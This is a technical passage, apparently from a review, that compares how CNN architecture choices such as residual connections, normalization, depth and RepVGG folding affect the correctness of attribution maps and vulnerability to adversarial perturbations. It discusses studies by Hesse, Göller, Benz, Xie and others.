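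With the basic rule, merging batch normalization into the convolution makes no difference. As a separate layer, batch normalization passes on a relevance of −1, which the convolution divides into −2 and 1, the same values the merged layer gives.

Some normalization layers are harder to merge. In DenseNet, some batch normalization layers follow a concatenation instead of a convolution, and a ReLU separates them from the next convolution. ConvNeXt's layer normalization has no fixed scale and shift to merge. Researchers who apply "the same LRP" to these networks therefore have to make further choices, which can affect the maps.

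### The same function with and without branches

RepVGG, a 2021 architecture, lets researchers compare a network with residual connections and a plain network that compute exactly the same function. During training, each block adds the outputs of up to three branches: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and, where the input and output have the same shape, the input itself. Each branch has its own batch normalization, and a ReLU follows the addition.

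After training, the three branches can be folded into a single 3×3 convolution. The first step merges each batch normalization layer into its branch. A 1×1 convolution is the same as a 3×3 convolution with zeros everywhere except the centre, and passing the input through unchanged is the same as a 1×1 convolution that copies each channel. All three branches are then 3×3 convolutions, and adding their weights and biases gives one convolution with the same output. The network becomes a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions and ReLUs, much like VGG. The blocks of ResNet-50 can't be folded this way because they have ReLUs between the bypassed convolutions.

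The two forms of RepVGG give the same output for every image, so they also have the same input gradient (unless a ReLU's input is exactly zero, where the derivative is undefined). Their input times gradient and Integrated Gradients maps also match, since both methods depend only on the input and its gradients. Grad-CAM also gives the same map if it uses a block's output, because folding does not change the feature maps between blocks.

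LRP can give different maps for the two forms. Take a block with two inputs, in which one branch passes on x₁ and the other computes −2x₁ + 3x₂. Their sum is

x₁ + (−2x₁ + 3x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂.

For x₁ = x₂ = 1, each branch equals 1 and the output is 2. If the output's relevance is also 2, the attributions to (x₁, x₂) are as follows.

| Method | Two branches | Folded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input times gradient | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
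| LRP, basic rule | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| LRP, positive contributions only | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

In the branched form, the z⁺-rule gives each branch a relevance of 1. The first branch passes its relevance to x₁. The second passes its relevance to x₂, because x₁ makes a negative contribution there. In the folded form, x₁ has a single weight of −1 and receives no relevance. Folding therefore moves half of the relevance from x₁ to x₂, although both forms compute the same function.

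Rao and colleagues constructed a more extreme case with the disconnected grids by inserting a layer before the first classification layer of VGG-19. Two new units in this layer add up the activations of the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign, and the next layer adds the two units so that they cancel. If the connected photograph contributes 1 and the others have a total activation of 9, the result is still 1 + 9 − 9 = 1. The z⁺-rule drops the −9 and assigns nine tenths of the relevance to photographs that can't affect the score. In the experiment, almost all the attribution moved to the disconnected photographs.

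Every residual block includes an addition in which contributions can cancel, even though real networks have no units designed to make LRP give misleading results. If LRP with modified rules gives different maps for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the difference may come from what the networks learned, or only from how their additions and normalization layers are written. Comparing the two forms of a trained RepVGG would show how much the way a network is written can change the maps, because both forms contain the same learned information.

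## Which architectures get the more correct attributions?

The published comparisons disagree. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) found more correct attributions on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, while Göller and colleagues judged VGG-16's explanations less faithful than ResNet-50's. The two groups used different tests, explanation methods and training for their networks, and neither changed only the residual connections.

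### Why networks are harder to compare than methods

The deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first, can give different scores for two networks even if their attribution maps are equally good. This is less of a problem when researchers compare two attribution methods on the same network, because the network's peculiarities affect both methods about equally.

One reason is calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a network with two classes favours one by a margin of 4, and deleting the two most important parts of the image lowers this margin to 2 and then to 1. Softmax turns the three margins into probabilities of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, which average 0.86. A second network, whose class scores are all half as large, makes the same predictions and has the same maps up to a constant factor. Its probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62, which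 average 0.74. A lower average counts as better in the deletion test, so the second network's maps score better only because it is less confident.

Deletion also produces images unlike those in the training set. A class score may fall because useful information is gone, or because the network has never seen a photograph with a blank square in it. Hesse and colleagues divided each image into 16 patches and deleted the one that did the most damage. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 41.9%. After further training on images with deleted patches, its accuracy was 76.9% on intact images and 54.0% on damaged ones. The loss shrank from 34 points to 23, so perhaps a third of it was due to unfamiliarity. (The network may also have learned to rely on more parts of the object at once.)

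Earlier remedies have drawbacks. A protocol called ROAR retrains the network after each round of deletion, so it evaluates each attribution method on a different network. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, as when a blank region has the outline of a fish. Other researchers kept only the 250 images that a network classified correctly with the most confidence, which reduces the calibration problem but may leave an unrepresentative sample.

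### The in-domain single-deletion score

The score that Hesse and colleagues propose deals with both problems. They compute it as follows.

1. Fine-tune a trained network on ImageNet for 30 epochs. In half of the training images, replace one randomly chosen patch out of 16 with zeros (the average colour).
2. For each validation image, record the score of the correct class. Then delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the score drops.
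3. Compute the attribution map of the intact image and add up its values within each patch.
4. Rank the patches by score drop and by attribution, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average this correlation over all validation images.

The Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Take an image with only four patches, whose deletion lowers the score by 4, 2, 1 and −1 (the score rises when the last patch disappears). If the map gives these patches 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, it swaps the second and third places. With d as the difference between a patch's two ranks and n as the number of patches, the correlation is

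1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6·2/60 = 0.8.

Doubling all the class scores would double the drops but not change their ranks, so the result would still be 0.8. A difference in confidence like the one in the two-class example therefore can't change the result. The blank patch is placed at random, so its position carries no information about the class.

The fine-tuning alters the network under study, though apparently not by much. It changed the probability of the correct class by an average of 0.049 for ResNet-50 and 0.028 for VGG-16, whereas the two original networks differed by 0.133. It also changed the Grad-CAM maps far less than the maps differed between the two architectures.

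A more serious limitation is that the score is based on deleting one patch at a time. If a photograph shows two goldfish, deleting either may barely affect the network's "goldfish" score, so both patches look unimportant even though the network needs one of them. Any deletion test of this kind treats the patches as if they contributed independently, which Hesse and colleagues accept in exchange for a simple explanation.

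In a linear network without biases, replacing a patch with zeros subtracts exactly the sum of the patch's input-times-gradient values from the output, so input-times-gradient would get a perfect score. One architecture can therefore score higher than another because its output is closer to a simple sum over patches.

### How well do the methods do on ResNet-50?

| Network and method | Score |
| --- | --- |
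| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients from a random baseline | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.236 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, RISE | 0.131 |
| ResNet-50, saliency map | 0.127 |
| ResNet-50, input times gradient | 0.070 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, its own maps | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33, its own maps | 0.797 |

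These scores are low. The best method for an ordinary ResNet-50 is Integrated Gradients starting from an image of uniformly random pixel values, and even its ranking of the patches agrees only weakly with the effects of deleting them.

The last two networks have explanations built into their design. B-cos replaces linear operations with ones that respond strongly only when the input lines up with the weights. BagNet-33 scores regions of 33×33 pixels separately and averages the results, so deleting a patch affects only the regions that overlap it. This averaging is close to the simple sum that the test favours, which probably explains much of BagNet's lead. Both networks are modified ResNet-50s that keep the residual connections, so these connections don't rule out a high score.

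Which attribution method scores best depends on the test. In the same single-deletion test without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scores highest on ResNet-50, with 0.342 against 0.261 for Integrated Gradients with a random baseline. When Hesse and colleagues deleted patches cumulatively, Grad-CAM's lead grew to 0.537 against 0.198. Whether it helps to keep the sign of the attributions also depends on the test. Integrated Gradients with a random baseline had an in-domain score of 0.255 with signed attributions and 0.125 with absolute values, but absolute values scored better in the cumulative test.

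A method can also do well because it resembles the test. KernelSHAP, which estimates importance by deleting many combinations of patches, was the strongest method on the in-domain score in *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026). But it fell behind others on FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird images, when the test altered the images in other ways. Integrated Gradients with a random baseline beat the ordinary version on ImageNet but lost to it on FunnyBirds.

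### Depth, width, normalization and biases

Hesse and colleagues scored many attribution methods on each network and called a design better if most of the methods scored higher on it.

| Change | Effect on the score | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, then 50, 101 and 152 layers | falls with depth | 70.6%, 76.9%, 77.9%, 78.8% |
| ResNet-50 to a wider ResNet-50 | falls for almost all methods | 76.9% to 78.5% |
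| ResNet-50 to a version without batch normalization | rises for all methods | 76.9% to 75.1% |
| Removing the remaining biases as well | rises again for almost all methods | 75.1% to 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | rises | 76.9% to 72.1% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, a vision Transformer | falls | 76.9% to 82.7% |

The effects of depth, normalization and biases also appeared in VGG networks, which makes it less likely that they are quirks of ResNets.

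The evidence on depth is the cleanest. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 use the same kind of block and differ only in how many they have. (ResNet-18 has a simpler block and fewer channels, so the step from 18 to 50 layers changes more than depth.)

The result for width is compatible with the work on initialization noise, in which Woerl and colleagues found that wider networks had more reproducible gradients. Two networks can produce similar maps that both predict the effects of deletion badly.

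Removing batch normalization eliminates some of the additive constants that many attribution methods leave out. That may be why the scores rise, but Hesse and colleagues note that normalization itself could be harmful. The ResNet-50 without batch normalization also needs a special initialization to train, so the two networks were not trained identically.

The evidence on biases is weaker and comes from a different test. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that has no biases, measuring how much of an image can be removed, starting with the least important pixels. Removing the biases improved attributions at some hidden layers but hardly changed those at the input, and the overall effect was small.

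All these comparisons use one pretrained network per design. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with five random seeds, the ranking of attribution methods was almost identical each time. But every run started from the same pretrained weights, so this is weak evidence about networks trained separately from scratch, whose maps can differ considerably. The ranking of methods also changed little when the number of patches or the fill colour changed. The ranking of architectures could be less stable in both cases.

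VGG-16 has fewer layers than ResNet-50 and no batch normalization, and the experiments within the ResNet family show that both of these raise the score. These differences can explain VGG-16's higher score without any effect from residual connections. Comparing ResNet-18 with a VGG-16 that has batch normalization would remove most of the difference in depth and normalization, but the two would still differ in their heads and downsampling as well as in residual connections.

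Accuracy could also affect how correct the attributions are. Hesse and colleagues plotted each network's best score against its accuracy and found that more accurate networks tended to have less correct attributions. They read this as support for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. For the same gain in accuracy, extra depth reduced correctness more than extra width did. On the networks with the highest scores, the best method was usually a variant of Grad-CAM. On the others, it was usually Integrated Gradients from a random baseline, perhaps because a map of the last layer misses too much of what a more complicated network does.

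The trade-off between accuracy and attribution correctness varies, however. The B-cos network is only about one point less accurate than ResNet-50 and scores higher. The networks in the plot also differ in many other ways, so it can't show that accuracy itself makes attributions worse.

Other tests can reverse the order of the networks. For example, ResNet-50's saliency maps scored better than VGG-16's in the insertion and deletion tests of Møller and colleagues. Those tests use class probabilities, so calibration and unfamiliar images may have contributed to the difference.

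### The case against VGG-16

Göller and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and analyzed 90 snapshots of them. They concluded that VGG-16 gives simpler but less faithful explanations than ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T.

Their results for attribution maps don't support that conclusion, since Grad-CAM's faithfulness showed no consistent trend with accuracy. The conclusion is based on results from CRAFT, a method that explains a network through concepts. It breaks the activations of the last convolutional layer into recurring patterns, such as a texture or a part of an object, and estimates how much each pattern affects the prediction.

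Göller and colleagues also tested CRAFT by removing the most important concepts first and measuring how much the prediction changed, and by retraining networks without the important concepts and measuring the loss in performance. On both tests, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T scored higher as they became more accurate, while VGG-16's scores stayed low.

These tests measure how well a list of concepts captures what matters in the last feature map, not whether an attribution map ranks the parts of an image correctly. Such a list might summarize VGG-16 less well because its fully connected head makes the prediction depend on where a pattern occurs as well as how strong it is, but the study does not test this.

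Calibration is a problem here too. The concept-removal test measures how much the prediction changes, and a network that is barely better than chance starts with little confidence, so removing a concept can't reduce it much. Some of the rise for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T could come from their growing confidence. That wouldn't explain why VGG-16 didn't improve as its accuracy rose, unless its confidence developed differently.

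### Does training make the explanations more robust?

The abstract of the same study states that ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T become less sensitive to small changes in the image as training progresses, but the results section reports that their sensitivity increased. With Grad-CAM, sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and rose slightly in ConvNeXt-T late in training. With CRAFT, ConvNeXt-T had the largest increase.

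The abstract is closer to the results if we read it as a comparison between architectures, but this reading holds only for Grad-CAM. With that method, VGG-16 had by far the most sensitive maps and ConvNeXt-T the least. With CRAFT, the order was reversed, and VGG-16 had the least sensitive maps.

The study's stated findings also conflict with its results on the "Correctness" tests, which randomize a network's weights. Göller and colleagues list improved Correctness among their findings for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, but CRAFT's score on one of these tests got worse in both networks as accuracy rose, and showed no clear trend in VGG-16. Grad-CAM's scores were all close to zero, and Göller and colleagues conclude in a footnote that the tests are unsuitable for that method.

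Residual connections can distort such tests. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and found that the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The residual connection carries a block's input past the randomized layer, so much of the computation survives. A correct explanation should therefore change little, but it would score worse on the test as a result. This may contribute to the worsening scores of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, which both have residual connections, although ConvNeXt-T still had the best average score of the three.

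Binder and colleagues also proved that random noise does very well on the usual version of the test. Two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity, so they seem to depend strongly on the network's weights even though they don't depend on them at all. A network with noisier gradients could therefore pass more easily than one with cleaner gradients.

### Stability on chest X-rays

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. They took three networks trained on ImageNet and trained only new classification layers on chest X-rays of five classes, then unfroze earlier layers and continued training. To keep changes in predictions from affecting the result, they used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

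Their main measure is overlap: the area that both maps highlight, divided by the area that at least one of them highlights.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM weights each position of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each channel a single weight. InceptionV3 and DenseNet-201 swap first and second place depending on the method, but ResNet50V2 ranks last with both. Elangovan and Ting describe the rankings as reversed, which is true only of the top two.

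Elangovan and Ting suggest that residual connections let ResNet50V2 reorganize its features more freely during fine-tuning, and that DenseNet's concatenations keep its features stable. They call these interpretations "hypothesis-generating", and no experiment in the study tests them by adding or removing the connections.

Maps with low overlap can still be correct. If fine-tuning changes which parts of an X-ray a network uses, a correct map has to change too. Fine-tuning may have changed ResNet50V2 the most.

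### Industrial inspection

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, paired four networks with the attribution methods they considered most natural for each. They trained the networks on wafer maps, 64×64 images that mark the defective chips on a silicon wafer, then removed pixels in the order of importance given by each attribution map. The scores below are areas under the curves of predicted probability as pixels are removed, so lower is better. The last column comes from a separate experiment with pretrained networks on photographs of manufactured products.

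| Network and method | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Product photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.671 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each image patch contributes. Swin-Tiny is a Transformer whose feature maps shrink in stages, as in a convolutional network. ViT-Tiny ranks first by a wide margin on the wafers when pixels are set to zero. When the pixels are blurred instead, ResNet-18 ranks first, and ViT-Tiny ranks last on the product photographs.

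On wafers, most of the gap in the first column comes from the explanation methods. When Jia and colleagues used RISE on all four networks, the scores fell to between 0.091 and 0.130. With Grad-CAM, ViT-Tiny's score rose to 0.492, about what a random order of pixels gives, and the two convolutional networks also did no better than a random order. On the product photographs, however, RISE's scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, so using one method for all the networks doesn't always make their scores similar.

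Jia and colleagues propose that a method is more faithful when it directly reads the quantities a network uses to make its decision, as attention rollout does in a vision Transformer. The Grad-CAM result on ViT-Tiny fits this idea, but rollout, unlike Grad-CAM, also combines information from every layer. They estimate approximately how much of rollout's advantage comes from each factor. They suggest that the order reverses on photographs because pretrained networks bring different features, but this explanation is untested.

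The small images may also have lowered Grad-CAM's scores. Swin-Tiny's last feature map has only 2×2 positions for a 64×64 image, and a standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 would shrink the image just as far. The Grad-CAM maps of the two convolutional networks did tend to highlight the same corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. The scores are therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs, where the last feature map has 7×7 positions.

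### Why do the studies disagree?

| Study | Test | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesse and colleagues | ranking of single-patch deletions | many attribution methods | VGG-16 above ResNet-50 above ViT-B/16 |
| Göller and colleagues | removal of concepts | CRAFT | ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T above VGG-16 |
| Göller and colleagues | correlation with removal of image parts | Grad-CAM | no consistent trend with accuracy |
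| Elangovan and Ting | overlap before and after fine-tuning | LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 last; top two depend on the method |
| Jia and colleagues | cumulative deletion | Grad-CAM, attention rollout, RISE | order depends on method, fill and dataset |

An architecture can have fairly good attribution maps and poor concept explanations, so the results for VGG-16 are less contradictory than they look. Confidence also affects the tests differently, because the concept-removal test depends on the size of the changes it measures, while ranking the patches discards the size of the changes in the class score.

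The two studies also trained their networks differently. Hesse and colleagues started from networks with 1,000 classes and then made them familiar with deleted patches. Göller and colleagues trained on 80 classes at a time, using 512×512-pixel images with no deleted patches. They also included networks with accuracies as low as 10%, which may have learned quite different features from those of a fully trained ImageNet classifier.

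Scoring both sets of networks with both tests would show how much of the disagreement comes from training and how much from the tests. For now, the single-deletion score is the better guide to attribution maps because it measures their correctness directly and can be compared across networks without relying on their confidence. Its result applies to pretrained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as whole designs.

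### Testing residual connections alone

None of these four studies compares two networks that differ only in their residual connections. Hesse and colleagues kept the residual connections in every ResNet they modified, and Jia and colleagues did not include a plain network.

Two other studies come closer, but neither compares the correctness of attributions between networks with and without residual connections. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) compares ResNet-34 with a version that has no residual connections, but it examines the images that units respond to most strongly rather than attributions. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) tests different ways for LRP to handle residual connections and finds that it matters to pass relevance through them. It uses the same network throughout,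 so its results show how to explain a ResNet but not whether a plain network would be easier to explain.

The missing experiment could compare two 18-layer architectures that Kaiming He and colleagues trained in 2015, a plain network and a ResNet. The two have the same normalization, downsampling and head, and nearly the same top-1 error (27.94% for the plain network and 27.88% for the ResNet). Researchers could train several copies of each from scratch, fine-tune them on images with deleted patches and compare their single-deletion scores. If the ResNets consistently scored higher or lower, the residual connections would be the likely cause. Repeating the test with the 34-layer pair from the same study could show whether the effect grows with depth, although the ResNet's accuracy advantage of 3.5 points would make that result harder to interpret.

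## Does architecture affect sensitivity to adversarial perturbations?

Architecture affects how easily a small perturbation changes a network's output, but training affects it more. In ordinary training, normalization has the clearest effect of any design choice, and it makes networks more vulnerable. In adversarial training, where the training images contain adversarial perturbations, a smooth activation function helped ResNet-50 more than extra depth did. Residual connections have shown no consistent effect.

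### From the gradient to the perturbation

Suppose an attacker may change each of an image's d pixel values by at most ε. For a small perturbation δ, the class score S changes by about

δ₁ · ∂S/∂x₁ + δ₂ · ∂S/∂x₂ + … + δ_d · ∂S/∂x_d.

To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker changes every pixel value by the full ε, in the direction of its derivative's sign. Each term then equals ε times the absolute value of the derivative, and the total change is about

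ε · Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|.

Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount.

A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values. If the mean absolute derivative is 0.001, the absolute derivatives sum to about 150.5. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a common choice of ε is 4/255, or about 0.016, so the attacker can change the score by 150.5 × 4/255, or about 2.4. If every derivative had a size of 0.001, changing each pixel value by ε in a random direction would typically change the score by only 0.006, about 390 times less, because the effects would mostly cancel.

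Whether 2.4 is enough to change the prediction depends on the gap between the two highest class scores. The perturbation needed to close the gap is roughly

ε ≈ gap / Σ_i |∂(gap)/∂x_i|.

Doubling all of a network's class scores doubles both the gap between any two scores and the gradient of that gap, so the perturbation size ε needed to change the prediction stays the same. Comparing the raw gradient sizes of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 therefore doesn't show which one is more vulnerable.

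Some attacks limit the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε instead of limiting the change per pixel. To first order, the best perturbation then points along the gradient and changes the score by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

These formulas are only estimates, because perturbing the image also changes the gradient. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested how useful the formulas are on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds and strengths of regularization, using perturbations of up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the training error's gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly. But all these networks had the same architecture, so the result doesn't show that gradient size ranks different architectures correctly.

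### Does image size matter more than architecture?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also argue that untrained networks become more vulnerable as images get larger, almost regardless of architecture. The simplest case is a single output unit connected to all d pixel values. Standard initialization gives its weights a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight has magnitude about 1/√d, and the sum of the d absolute weights grows as √d.

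For a deep ReLU network, the proof adds up the contributions of all open paths from a pixel to the output, much like the proof by Balduzzi and colleagues. A unit with n inputs has weights of variance 2/n, and its ReLU is on half the time, so it contributes a factor of (2/n) · ½ = 1/n to the expected square of a path's contribution. If we walk backward from the output and choose one of the n inputs at random at every unit, the probability of following a given path is the product of the same factors 1/n. The walk must end at some pixel value, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. If the connections treat all pixels alike, the walk ends at each pixel value with probability 1/d.

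A typical derivative is therefore about 1/√d in size, and the sum of absolute derivatives grows as √d. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 images makes this sum seven times larger, regardless of the number of layers or the filter sizes.

The theorem covers stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers with random weights. It doesn't cover residual connections, whose weight is fixed at 1. It also has an exception for average pooling, whose weights are smaller than the initialization would give, so each 2×2 average pool should halve the gradient.

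Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this exception by training 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three kinds of downsampling: average pooling, max pooling and striding. After training, the accuracies were very close, but the networks with average pooling were more robust. The benefit was smaller than predicted because these networks' gradients grew about tenfold during training.

One experiment tested the effect of image size by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. Networks with nearly the same structure and equal numbers of parameters were trained at each size. After training, the sum of absolute derivatives still grew in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and vulnerability increased with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training removed this growth. The results support the prediction about image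 size, but they don't test whether architecture matters after training, because the networks were so similar.

Even the effect of image size depends on training. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) enlarged handwritten digits from 28 to 84 pixels per side and attacked small fully connected networks. Accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% to 47.6% without batch normalization and from 22.9% to 6.1% with it. Without batch normalization but with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels.

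*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, studies convolutional networks that distinguish two classes, also at random initialization. Such results suggest that these architectures are vulnerable by default, but they can't be used to rank trained networks by vulnerability.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 trained ImageNet networks from seven families, including VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet. They drew 1,000 validation images, excluded those the attacked network misclassified, and searched for the smallest perturbation to each remaining image that made the network predict a chosen wrong class. One attack minimized the largest change to any pixel, and another minimized the perturbation's Euclidean length.

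More accurate networks generally needed smaller perturbations. For the largest change per pixel, Su and colleagues fitted

perturbation = 0.029 · ln(error) + 0.062,

where error is the fraction of misclassified images. This gives 0.026 for a network with VGG-16's accuracy of 71.5% and 0.018 for one with the 77.8% of ResNet-152 (in its pre-activation version). Halving the error reduces the required perturbation by 0.02.

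They call this a scaling law, but they fitted it to only six networks, chosen for their combinations of accuracy and robustness, which were the best in the study. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. A small MobileNet was among the most vulnerable networks, although its accuracy of 59.1% was much lower than VGG-16's.

Networks in the same family had similar robustness despite large differences in size, so Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than the number of parameters. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were slightly more robust to perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. However, the study compared existing trained networks. The families differ in training procedure and image size as well as architecture, so VGG's advantage over ResNet can't be attributed to any one design choice.

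### Normalization makes networks more vulnerable

Batch normalization is easier to isolate because VGG works with or without it. Galloway and colleagues trained an 8-layer VGG on photographs of house numbers, using five random seeds. Batch normalization raised ordinary accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5% but lowered accuracy under attack from 27.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under attack from 52.9% to 35.7%.

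The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction of the gradient's signs and trims the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy under an attack.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found the same effect in VGG and ResNet. The table lists ordinary accuracy, then robust accuracy for perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25.

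| Dataset and network | No normalization | Batch normalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 71.6% / 15.6% | 73.4% / 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.6% / 28.0% | 76.5% / 19.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.9% / 34.0% | 93.7% / 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2% / 29.2% | 95.6% / 9.2% |

Higher accuracy does not explain the lower robustness. ResNet-50 with layer normalization was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the version without normalization (71.1% versus 71.6%), yet its robust accuracy was only 17.4%. Instance and group normalization, which also compute their statistics separately for each image, had similar effects.

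The fixed averages that batch normalization uses after training can't fully explain these results, because layer, instance and group normalization also cause harm and have no stored averages. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the harm to those averages, which no longer fit once adversarial perturbations shift the values inside the network.

Benz and colleagues propose that normalization helps a network learn non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. To test this, they trained ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which only non-robust features predicted the labels. The network began to learn after about 25 epochs with batch normalization, but its accuracy stayed at chance (10%) without it. On images whose robust and non-robust features indicated different classes, the predictions of the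 network without batch normalization matched the robust features throughout training. With batch normalization, the predictions matched the robust features at first and the non-robust features later.

The effect must come from the weights learned during training, because merging a trained network's batch normalization into its convolutions would leave the network equally vulnerable.

The effect also depends on the kind of training. When Benz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on adversarial images only, batch normalization made no difference to its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They suggest that adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features anyway.

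### What about residual connections?

In the table of results for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the two networks have the same ImageNet accuracy without normalization, and ResNet-50 has much higher robust accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 has the higher robust accuracy, both with and without batch normalization. The comparison doesn't support a general claim about residual networks, because the order reverses between datasets and the two architectures also differ in depth, downsampling and classification head.

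The results also depend on the kind of attack. When Benz and colleagues limited each pixel change to 1/255, robust accuracy on ImageNet without normalization was 1.8% for VGG-16 and 2.2% for ResNet-50. This attack is much stronger than the small limit suggests, because changing all 150,528 values in an image by 1/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.5, six times the limit in the table. For a CIFAR-10 image, the length would be about 0.22.

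Galloway and colleagues noticed that their residual networks had lower robust accuracy than their VGG networks on CIFAR-10, but the two kinds of network also differed in depth and width. The researchers recommended that future work isolate the role of residual connections.

Benz and colleagues removed the residual connections from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training error at an image and at a slightly noisy copy of it. Removing the connections from a 20-layer ResNet had little effect on this similarity. In a 56-layer ResNet, it had a large effect early in training but only a marginal one by the end.

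The work on shattered gradients left open whether the benefits of residual connections at initialization survive training. In these networks, they mostly didn't. However, the test covers only small images and moderate depths, and it measures gradient stability rather than robust accuracy.

### Smooth activation functions

For each batch, adversarial training first searches for perturbations that increase the training error, then updates the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed images. Both steps use gradients. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argues that ReLU weakens both steps because its derivative jumps from 0 to 1.

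They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 per pixel and tested it with 200 steps of PGD. At first, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and replaced only its derivative in the backward pass with that of a smooth approximation, parametric softplus:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), with α = 10.

They then used smooth functions in both the forward and backward passes. SmoothReLU is another approximation of ReLU and, like ReLU, is zero for negative inputs. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input.

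| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth derivative when computing perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth derivative when updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth derivative in both steps | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Using parametric softplus in both the forward and backward passes gave a robust accuracy of 38.7%, 5.7 points higher than ReLU. Changing only the derivative used in the backward pass, while keeping ReLU in the finished network, gained 3.9 points. About two thirds of the 5.7-point gain therefore came from better training rather than from a different activation function in the finished network.

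Another experiment supports the role of smoothness. The activation function ELU has a parameter, and its derivative has a jump unless that parameter is 1. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points with ELU, but by only 0.5 points with CELU, a version that stays smooth.

On CIFAR-10 the results were less consistent. Softplus raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 by 2.3 points and GELU raised it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU lowered it considerably. Those two also increased the error on the training images, so the drop was at least partly a training problem. SiLU's large gain on ImageNet may not carry over to other datasets and training settings.

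### Depth, width and block design

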